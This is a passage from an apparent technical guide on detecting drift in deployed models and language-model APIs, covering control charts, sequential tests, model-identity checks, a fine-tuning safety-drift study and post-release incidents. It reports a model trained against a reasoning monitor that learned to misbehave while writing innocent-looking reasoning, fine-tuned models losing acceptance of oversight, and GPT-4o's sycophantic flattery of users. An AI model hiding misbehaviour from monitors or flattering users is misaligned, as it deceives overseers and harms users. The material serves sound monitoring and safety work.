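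du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap instead, by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. The overlap is 99.5% for the bank and 80% for the lender with four bins. Potgieter and colleagues keep a significance test but change the question. The bank first decides how far any bin may move, for example by five points, and then tests whether the movement exceeds that limit.

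A large, real shift can be harmless or even helpful. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, moved an income-prediction model from California to other parts of the United States. The average inputs in Washington DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% in California to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

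The same thing could happen at the phone company. Its assistant answers 95% of questions about ordinary bills correctly, but only 75% of those about charges abroad. If the share of questions about charges abroad fell from 35% to 10% in winter, the index would be 0.39, far above the cut-off, while accuracy would rise from 88% to 93%. But if the refund period changed and every answer about refunds became wrong, the index could stay near zero.

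So a test of the inputs can't replace a test of the errors. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes testing the two separately, with the test for worse performance run after any significant change in the data. The company sets a tolerance in advance, and the second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than that. This saves effort if correct answers take a lot of work to get, but a company that checked performance only after a change in the inputs would miss the refund problem.

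### Control charts for the error rate

When correct answers do arrive, the company can plot the error rate on a *control chart*, which factories have used since the 1930s. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. Suppose a different system has a baseline error rate of 5% and its owner marks 200 answers a day. The standard deviation of the daily rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the alarm level is 9.6%. If the true rate rose to 7%, the measured rate would exceed the alarm level on only about 7% of days, and the owner would wait two weeks on average for an alarm.

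The Shewhart chart is slow here because it treats each day separately. A week in which every day is slightly worse than expected is good evidence of a change, even if no single day stands out. The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up these small excesses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual formula for detecting a rise:

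*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − μ₀ − *k*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of errors on day *i*, μ₀ is the number expected from the baseline, and *k* is an allowance, often half a standard deviation, that stops ordinary noise from building up. The sum *S* never goes below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline. An alarm is raised when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. A higher *h* means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

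For 200 answers a day and a 5% baseline, μ₀ is 10 errors and *k* is about 1.5, so the sum grows on any day with more than 11.5 errors. A common choice for *h* is five standard deviations, or about 15. After a rise to 7%, this chart takes about a week to raise an alarm, half as long as the Shewhart chart. If the rate stays at 5%, each chart gives a false alarm roughly once a year or less.

The calculation depends on the 5% baseline being right. Suppose the true error rate was always 7%, and the baseline came out as 5% because the test questions happened to suit the system. With only 200 questions, about one test in six would give 5% or less. The table shows a typical first week of real use, in which the system makes 98 errors in 1,400 answers, or 7%.

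| Day | Errors in 200 answers | Sum with the recorded baseline of 5% | Sum with the true baseline of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 17 | **17.5: alarm** | 1.5 |

A CUSUM is good at detecting small lasting differences, including those caused by small errors in its own baseline. The owner gets an alarm on day 7 and starts looking for a change that hasn't happened. Resetting the chart doesn't help, because the sum will climb again in about another week.

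Errors in estimating the baseline can change how often a chart gives false alarms, even when the baseline is large. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) set up a CUSUM chart that would give a false alarm every 100 observations on average if the baseline were known exactly. When they estimated the baseline from past data, the real average was often much shorter or longer, even with 1,000 past observations. Their remedy is to resample the past data many times to see how much the estimated baseline varies, then raise the alarm threshold until the average interval between false alarms is at least 100 observations in 90% of cases. The higher threshold makes the chart slightly slower to detect real changes.

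For very low error rates, the baseline sample may have to be unrealistically large. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper-sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, therefore strongly recommend monitoring a continuous quantity instead where one exists. For example, a company worried about rare harmful answers might chart a harm score for every answer rather than only count the harmful ones.

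A CUSUM can also track quantities other than error counts. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses one to detect whether and when a model's stated probabilities stop matching the actual rate of events. In one example, a factory predicts which parts will fail inspection and then changes its materials supplier. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that ran a CUSUM on the MMD statistic to track changes in audio recordings.

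Unlike these charts, ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing") doesn't need a fixed baseline. The program keeps a list of recent results and tries many places to split it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance can explain, it reports a change and discards the older part. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 15% on Tuesday, the program will discard most results from before Tuesday once it has seen enough new ones, and the remaining average will be close to 15%. This gives the company an approximate date for the change and an up-to-date error rate. But the program then compares new results with the 15% rate, so the company still needs its original baseline to know how much worse the system has become.

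### Checking every day

If the company tests a fresh sample at the 5% level every day for 30 days and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Most monitoring systems also track more than one indicator. With 20 indicators, the company would run 600 tests over the same 30 days and should expect about 30 false alarms.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each one has to be significant at the 0.17% level, which raises the alarm threshold from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors. The smallest drift that a single day's test has an 80% chance of detecting then grows by about 42%. The company also has to decide in advance when to stop testing.

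Pooling all the data so far and retesting the total each day doesn't solve the problem either. False alarms build up more slowly because successive totals share most of their data, but they still build up. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary bound that should fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they checked it repeatedly as the data grew to 1,000 cases, the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%.

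Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at the same time with a stated probability, however often anyone checks the data. Their method has four steps.

1. From the baseline data, calculate an upper bound *U* on the baseline error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest rise that is acceptable.
3. After each new result, calculate a lower bound *L* on the live error rate from the confidence sequence.
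4. Raise an alarm if *L* > *U* + ε.

If the chance that *U* is wrong is at most 2.5%, and the chance that any value in the sequence *L* is wrong is also at most 2.5%, then the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the inputs keep changing, as long as the average error rate stays within the tolerance.

The method also handles an uncertain baseline better than the CUSUM does. If the baseline test found 10 errors in 200 answers, *U* is about 9%, which is still above the true rate of 7%. However, the method raises alarms later. In one of the simulations, 1,000 baseline cases gave a margin of about 2.5 points. If the phone company had a similar margin, a baseline error rate of 12% and a tolerance of five points, it would get no alarm until it could show that the live error rate was above 19.5%. A larger baseline test would narrow the margin and so lead to earlier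 alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits to one side was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. The method raised alarms for the shifted digits and generally raised none for blurred ones.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a related approach called "testing by betting". Suppose the company will accept an error rate of up to 10%. It starts with one imaginary pound and bets on every marked answer. An error doubles the money, and a correct answer reduces it by a ninth. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average result of a bet is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the game is fair. A player in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning one pound into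 20. The company can check its total after every bet and raise an alarm at 20 pounds, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true error rate is 20%, the money grows by about 4.5% per answer, and the alarm comes after roughly 70 answers.

How quickly these methods react depends on which error rate they follow. When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If the assistant's error rate jumped from 12% to 24% after a year, its average would take more than eight months to rise by five points. One solution is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them does, but this weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, false alarms are at least 20 days apart on average, so the company would need to set that chance much lower. *Sequential change detection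 via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a different construction, whose expected delay in detecting a change gets shorter as the harm gets larger.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applies tests of this kind to models that predict which homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more homeowners repay early, and a model can underestimate the total while still ranking borrowers well. A lender can easily correct the total, but a weaker link between scores and outcomes calls for a review of the model. To test only that link, Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and examines which loans were repaid early.

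Xu used data from 2001 to 2003 as the baseline and monitored six versions of the models from 2004 to 2015. The test for the total raised an alarm on all six, but the test for a weaker link did so on only one. Xu also simulated how the AUC, the ranking measure described earlier, would behave if the link never changed. For a model that the lender retrained every year, changes in the loans and in the number of repayments reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in the AUC (95% interval 57% to 100%). A lender that watched only the AUC would probably have spent much of its time investigating changes in its customers.

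### Late and missing answers

All these tests of the error rate need correct answers. A lender that predicts defaults over 12 months has to wait 12 months to count them. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait a "blind period". The wait is shorter for card fraud, which usually comes to light within days or weeks, when customers report charges they did not make.

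The answers that arrive first can also be misleading. A lender learns of a March default in March, but learns that a borrower has repaid normally only at the end of the year. A default rate calculated in March from the known outcomes would therefore be 100%. The lender can avoid this by comparing loans of the same age, such as January's loans after three months with earlier loans after three months.

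While waiting for answers to be marked, a company can estimate a model's accuracy from the model's own confidence. In *confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE), the expected accuracy is the average probability that the model assigns to its chosen answers. If a model is 90% confident in 600 cases and 70% confident in 400, the estimate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82%. If harder cases become more common and the numbers change to 400 and 600, the estimate falls to 78%.

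*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) states that the method assumes calibrated probabilities and no concept drift. If the phone company changed its refund period and the model stayed 90% confident in the old answer, the estimated accuracy would not change. Solozobov points out that concept drift also damages calibration, so the method tends to overestimate accuracy when a reliable figure is most needed.

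Other methods use different signals. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes several families besides those based on confidence:

- *Agreement.* The developer trains several models and treats more disagreement between them as a sign of lower accuracy.
- *Regression.* The developer measures how accuracy fell on other shifted datasets and predicts the fall on the new one.
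- *Auxiliary task.* The model also learns a second task whose correct answers are available immediately, and its accuracy on that task stands in for accuracy on the main one.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present D3M, a monitor that uses disagreement between models and is designed to avoid raising alarms when a shift is harmless. They report few false alarms under such shifts on standard tests and a large hospital dataset. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to models that update themselves during use, and includes a version that relies on the model's uncertainty instead of correct answers.

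No method that uses only the inputs and the model's outputs can detect every kind of concept drift. If customers ask the same questions and an unchanged model gives the same answers, the data look the same even if those answers are no longer right. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial drift and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect signals detected the drift every time the inputs had changed, but never when only the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to cause drift that these signals miss, by making their transactions look like everyone else's.

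*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of human marks with many marks from another model. Suppose a grading model marks 1,500 of the assistant's answers and finds 10% wrong. A person marks another 100 and finds 14 wrong, while the grading model finds 11 wrong in the same 100. The grader's error rate for those 100 is three percentage points lower than the person's, so the corrected estimate is 10 + (14 − 11) = 13%. The correction removes the grader's bias on average, however poor the grader is, and a good grader makes the estimate more precise. The 100 answers must be a random sample. If the person marks only answers that customers complained about, the correction will be wrong.

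Zhang and colleagues build this estimate into a test that remains valid however often the results are checked. At each step they had one human-checked case and 15 unchecked ones, and they allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm. In an experiment with images, the error rate passed the acceptable level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a test using only the checked cases. A method that used no human-checked cases raised no alarm before the experiment ended. With a language model that answered exam-style questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test using only checked cases did so at about step 530. Adding the machine marks therefore shortened the delay by a fifth in the image experiment and an eighth in the language model experiment. A stronger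 grading model shortened it further.

The company can also choose when to pay for marking. If it marks one answer in every 100 and the assistant gets worse just after a marked one, 99 answers will pass before it has any new evidence. Cao proves that no rule based only on past marks can avoid a delay of this order in the worst case. Monitoring the inputs for shifts can shorten the delay. In Cao's method, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive marking, and an alarm is raised only if the marked errors justify it. A second rule keeps some answers being marked when the inputs look normal, in case the meaning of the inputs has changed.

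This makes the input tests useful without treating every shift as harmful, but it can be expensive. In Cao's experiments, a lasting harmless shift made the method request the correct answer for almost every input, because it had set its marking budget using the original data. The phone company's summer rush of questions about charges abroad could have the same effect every year.

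## Detecting changes in the behaviour of language models

If the phone company's results get worse in live use, the cause could be the assistant or the customers. To test the assistant alone, the company can give it the same 500 test questions in March and June, word for word, with the same settings and the same grader, and compare the replies.

The simplest way to detect a change is to compare scores. Suppose a model's score falls from 92% to 90% because 25 answers went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The paired test described earlier gives *z* = 10 / √40 ≈ 1.6, so the fall could be due to chance.

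A second comparison is the share of outcomes that changed, here 40 of the 500 marks, or 8%. If the company ran a null test in March and only eight marks changed, the assistant is almost certainly behaving differently in June, even though it isn't clearly worse. The company should count changed marks or changed answers, not changed wording, because Nicholson got a new text in almost every run at a temperature of 0.7.

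The third approach, which needs no marks, treats the March and June replies as two samples and tests whether they could have come from the same model.

### What users of a hosted model can observe

Most companies that use a language model send requests to a provider through an API (an interface that lets one program use another) instead of running the model themselves. They can see the reply, its length, how long it took to arrive and sometimes the probabilities the model gave to the first few words, but not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the provider's safety filters or the machines that run the model. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system and ordinary randomness can all produce the same change in a reply. A user can therefore detect a change without knowing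 what caused it.

Providers often let users *pin* a version by choosing a name, usually one with a date in it, that should always refer to the same model. Other names switch to each new version when the provider releases it. With a pinned version, the phone company decides when to upgrade and can test the new model against the old one first.

Other things can change even when a company pins a model version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a provider may change its software or hardware, and might quietly serve a cheaper version of the model at busy times. Users have no practical way to check. A pinned assistant also keeps giving the old refund period after the company changes it. Pinned versions eventually expire, so the company can only postpone an upgrade.

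### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. Chishti and colleagues cite it as evidence of drift without any version change, but OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate dated versions, so the study measured the difference between known versions.

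GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider, but Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. They also tested 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. In most cases neither version did the divisions, even when it listed the numbers it should divide by. On their evidence,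 the two versions were about equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell between versions, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This doesn't quite fit the idea that both versions were guessing. If half of the numbers were composite and accuracy on the primes was still 97.6%, the March version must have got about 70% of the composites right. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, to stop models from taking shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March version may have been able to spot composites with small factors but not the harder ones.

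The model's behaviour had certainly changed. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but the June version simply answered yes or no, so the average reply shrank from 821 characters to four. Narayanan and Kapoor also reproduced this change. How much it lowered the score depended on which numbers were in the test.

The programming result depended on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues sent each reply, unedited, to a website that checks solutions to programming problems, and the model's score fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the reply invalid as a program. When the researchers removed everything that was not code, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%. With only 50 problems, the 18-point gain from March to June is about 1.9 standard errors if the two sets of results are treated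 as independent, so it may be partly luck.

Neither scoring rule is wrong. A company whose software ran the model's code unedited would have had a serious failure in June, which the 10% figure describes accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do, from its *behaviour*, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Many readers took the 10% as a measure of capability, when it measures behaviour.

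Formatting can also make the older version look worse. In another test, a program used GPT-4 to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and the score rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with the later one. In the example Chen and colleagues give, the March version had found the right answer, but the program couldn't read it because it was in the wrong format.

The study also shows that many answers can change even when average accuracy changes little. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some of the March version's mistakes and made new ones. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the versions. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed, so most of the 27% was a real difference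 between versions.

### A moving name

A change in a model's behaviour is harder to notice when the model's name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusion or believe in conspiracies. Another language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A grader scored every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

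A project from October 2025 compared its results with those of an earlier project, which had used the same 14 opening messages in August. Both used the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest". In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, with each instance weighted by its strength. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

OpenAI's documentation describes the name as leading to the version of GPT-5 currently used in ChatGPT, so the model behind it could change at any time. Anyone who had recorded only the name in August would have had a baseline for a model they could no longer reach. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a change in the test or the grader is a less likely explanation for the reversal. But 14 conversations is a small sample, and the size of the reversal depends on who marks the replies. The tenfold ratios come from a language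 model's scores. Two human graders also marked the October conversations, and by their scores helpful behaviour was about 2.6 times as common as harmful behaviour.

Kirgis and colleagues also held the conversations with GPT-4o on ChatGPT's website. By the human scores, the model showed about 40% less harmful behaviour there than through the API and referred users to outside help 40 times as much. The website may add its own instructions and filters. A baseline measured through the API can therefore be wrong for the website from the first day, even if the underlying model is the same.

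### Tests of model identity

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) divides the work into an initial stage, which records how the model behaves, and a detection stage. The detection stage has to be cheap because users must run it often to catch unannounced changes.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin apply the maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel test described earlier, to replies. They measure the similarity of two replies by counting the characters or words that match at the same positions. The test indicates a change if June replies differ from March replies clearly more than March replies differ from one another. A stricter kernel that counts two replies as similar only if they are identical could in theory detect any difference, but it would need an enormous sample because almost every long reply is unique.

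Exact matching works well when there are only a few possible outcomes. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it for an agent's choice of tools. Suppose the phone company's agent, given a refund request, looks up the order first in 70% of runs, pays the refund at once in 20% and calls a person in 10%. Later the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. The squared discrepancy is (0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.2 − 0.4)² + 0² = 0.08, and with enough runs the test can detect any change in the shares. This change matters to the company because the agent now pays twice as many refunds without looking up the order first.

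If the provider serves an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, the user can compare it with a local copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes such a test by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the tester takes one reply from the provider and about 100 from the local copy, then ranks the provider's reply among them by the probability the local copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the provider's replies consistently rank among the less probable ones, the provider is running a different model.

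Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, and the test uses these in four steps.

1. Send the single letter "x" several times and ask for one token in reply.
2. For each candidate token, average its log probability over the requests.
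3. Do the same later, and average the absolute differences between the old and new values.
4. Shuffle the old and new requests many times to see how large a difference chance could produce.

If three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.10 and now have −0.62, −1.05 and −2.13, the absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, and the statistic is their mean, 0.10. The shuffling is necessary because the values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the provider processes many users' requests together.

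Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small models and found that it could detect a single step of further training. They scored each method by its AUC, which here is the chance that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Their method scored 0.92, a 100-question algebra test 0.88 and model equality testing 0.67. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with their method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with model equality testing. A company that depends on one model can afford any of these, but the difference is large for someone who monitors hundreds.

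They then checked 189 API endpoints (each a particular model from a particular provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The team found no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints, but with 6.9 years of combined observation, that is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 per endpoint per year. The team's strict threshold would also miss small changes.

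Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities this method requires. The method also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and one of the 37 changes was probably a superficial one in how the model splits up text. It works best as a trigger for further testing. When the cheap test detects a change, the phone company can run its 500 questions to find out whether anything its customers care about has changed.

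### Drift of a known size

A safety test needs evidence that it would detect a harmful change. Kaplan obtained this evidence by deliberately causing drift in two open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot. Kaplan *fine-tuned* (further trained) both models on answers to 6,000 medical questions, using a known share of subtly harmful answers that ranged from none to all.

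Any further training can change a model, so Kaplan compared each version with a copy trained only on correct answers to the same questions. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested for *self-interest*, meaning whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task required. Another 30 tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified. A further 35 single prompts were plainly harmful requests. A separate language model graded the replies.

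The null test showed only the differences expected by chance. The minimum detectable drift in self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, because the model gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time and its results varied little. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. The minimum detectable drift for the harmful requests was 11 to 23 points, so this test could detect only a large change in refusals.

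The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the training data was harmful, a tester who ran the model with reasoning on would have found a shift of about one point and could have ruled out a shift of more than three points. With reasoning off, the same model had shifted by 30 points. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and to 2% with reasoning on. Measurements of the model's internal state agreed with the results for reasoning off, so the training had clearly changed the model.

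The 30-point figure is uncertain, because two later experiments repeated what should be the same condition and found shifts of 20.9 and 22.9 points. All three shifts are far larger than one point, so the main result still holds.

Very little reasoning hid most of the change. In one later experiment, letting the model reason for at most 256 tokens, roughly a paragraph or two, reduced the shift from 20.9 points to 4.7. Kaplan suggests that the medical answers contained no reasoning, so training on them mainly affected how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. The model's reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers, so it did not seem to be concealing bad intentions.

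Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. A safety baseline measured with reasoning on is weak evidence of how such a product will behave, so Kaplan recommends testing both ways. Training on good data can also reduce refusals. After training on correct medical advice alone, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan treats these figures as exploratory, but a phone company that trains a model on its own best answers would still have reason to repeat its refusal tests.

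### Why an overall score missed the change

Before the main study, Kaplan tried a broader set of questions on seven dimensions of safe behaviour. After training on entirely harmful data, Qwen's overall score had fallen by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so the overall score showed no clear sign of drift. But the scores for self-interest and accepting oversight had fallen by about 18 and 16 points respectively.

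Averaging dilutes a change faster than it reduces noise. Suppose one of *k* equally noisy dimensions shifts by *d* and the others stay the same. The average shifts by *d*/*k*, while its standard error shrinks only from *s* to *s*/√*k*, so

*z* for the average = (*d* / *k*) / (*s* / √*k*) = (*d* / *s*) / √*k*

The interval for self-interest ran from about 7 to 30 points, which implies a standard error of about 6. An 18-point fall is 3 standard errors when self-interest is measured alone, but only 1.1 when it is averaged with six unchanged dimensions. An improvement in one dimension can also offset a fall in another in the overall score.

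Testing seven dimensions separately makes a false alarm more likely. The correction described earlier raises the alarm threshold from 1.96 to about 2.7 standard errors, and the fall in self-interest would still exceed it. The two largest falls are also likely to be partly due to chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those dimensions and measured them again. The fall in self-interest was then 12 points instead of 18.

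Chishti and colleagues recommend the same approach for companies, with separate tests for each kind of risk, such as insecure code or badly formatted output. Their own trial, in which they ran 25 prompts by hand three to five times each on several Claude models, is only suggestive. One model's database code passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they read as a possible silent change. The failure could also have been chance, since some of their prompts passed in one run and failed in another anyway.

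Kaplan's results come from two small models, two topics of training data and short chats. Most of the harmful shares had only one training run. The questions were easy to recognise as tests. Kaplan did not study updates by providers or models that hide drift on purpose. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides as much in larger models.

### When the grader changes

Kaplan argues that a fixed grader doesn't have to be more capable than the model it marks, because the grader's errors largely cancel out in a comparison.

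Sooner or later the company will have to replace its grader, for example because the provider retires the model that does the marking. If it kept the old replies, it can have both graders mark both sets. Suppose the results are these:

| | March replies | June replies |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 92% | 90% |
| New grader | 88% | 83% |

A company that compared the old grader's March score with the new grader's June score would report a fall of nine points. The fall is two points if the old grader scores both months and five if the new one does. The results differ because the new grader gives lower scores to something that has become more common, perhaps correct answers that leave out a fee. Somebody has to read the replies the graders score differently to choose between the two-point and five-point figures.

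A grader that is a hosted model can also change without anyone replacing it. To check for this, the company can have the grader mark the same stored replies before every comparison. At the rate in Kaplan's study, about nine changed labels in 600 would be normal. If 40 changed, the company should investigate the grader before attributing any change to the assistant.

Even an unchanged grader can misjudge a model if it relies on the model's written reasoning, because training can change what the model writes. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model during training whenever a second model detected misbehaviour from its reasoning. The penalised model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

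A monitor that counts misbehaviour only by reading a model's reasoning could report an improvement that has not happened. A comparison of two versions of a model should therefore also count misbehaviour in the model's actions, such as its changes to files.

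## Language models that got worse after release, and what their tests had missed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several cases in which a language model, or the software around it, got worse after release. In most of these cases, tests before release had shown nothing alarming. Outsiders can't check most of the figures, because the companies investigated themselves.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

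On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release the next day and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the behaviour was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

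OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The company did not publish a figure for how much more the new version flattered them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal during training. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

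Before release, the results of the fixed tests had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no release test for it that could have confirmed the testers' impression. OpenAI decided to rely on the fixed tests and the A/B test, and released the model.

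A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on those ratings. If users prefer the more flattering of two replies 55% of the time, a model that flatters more will do better in the test, and adding users will only make the improvement look more certain.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is the testers' judgement.

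### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's Claude models got worse that summer, though their training had not changed. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models.

- *Misrouted requests.* From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent many more to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.
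- *Corrupted output.* From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. Willison (2025) quotes an incident notice that puts the degradation of Claude Opus 4.1 at 56.5 hours, and Sonnet 4 had the problem until 2 September.
- *Dropped words.* Two parts of the calculation worked at different numerical precision and sometimes disagreed about which token was the most probable, so that token could disappear. Anthropic had used a workaround since December 2024. In late August engineers fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

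Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. It deployed the fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

Anthropic's normal checks include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a trial on small "canary" groups before a wider release. They missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company said it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

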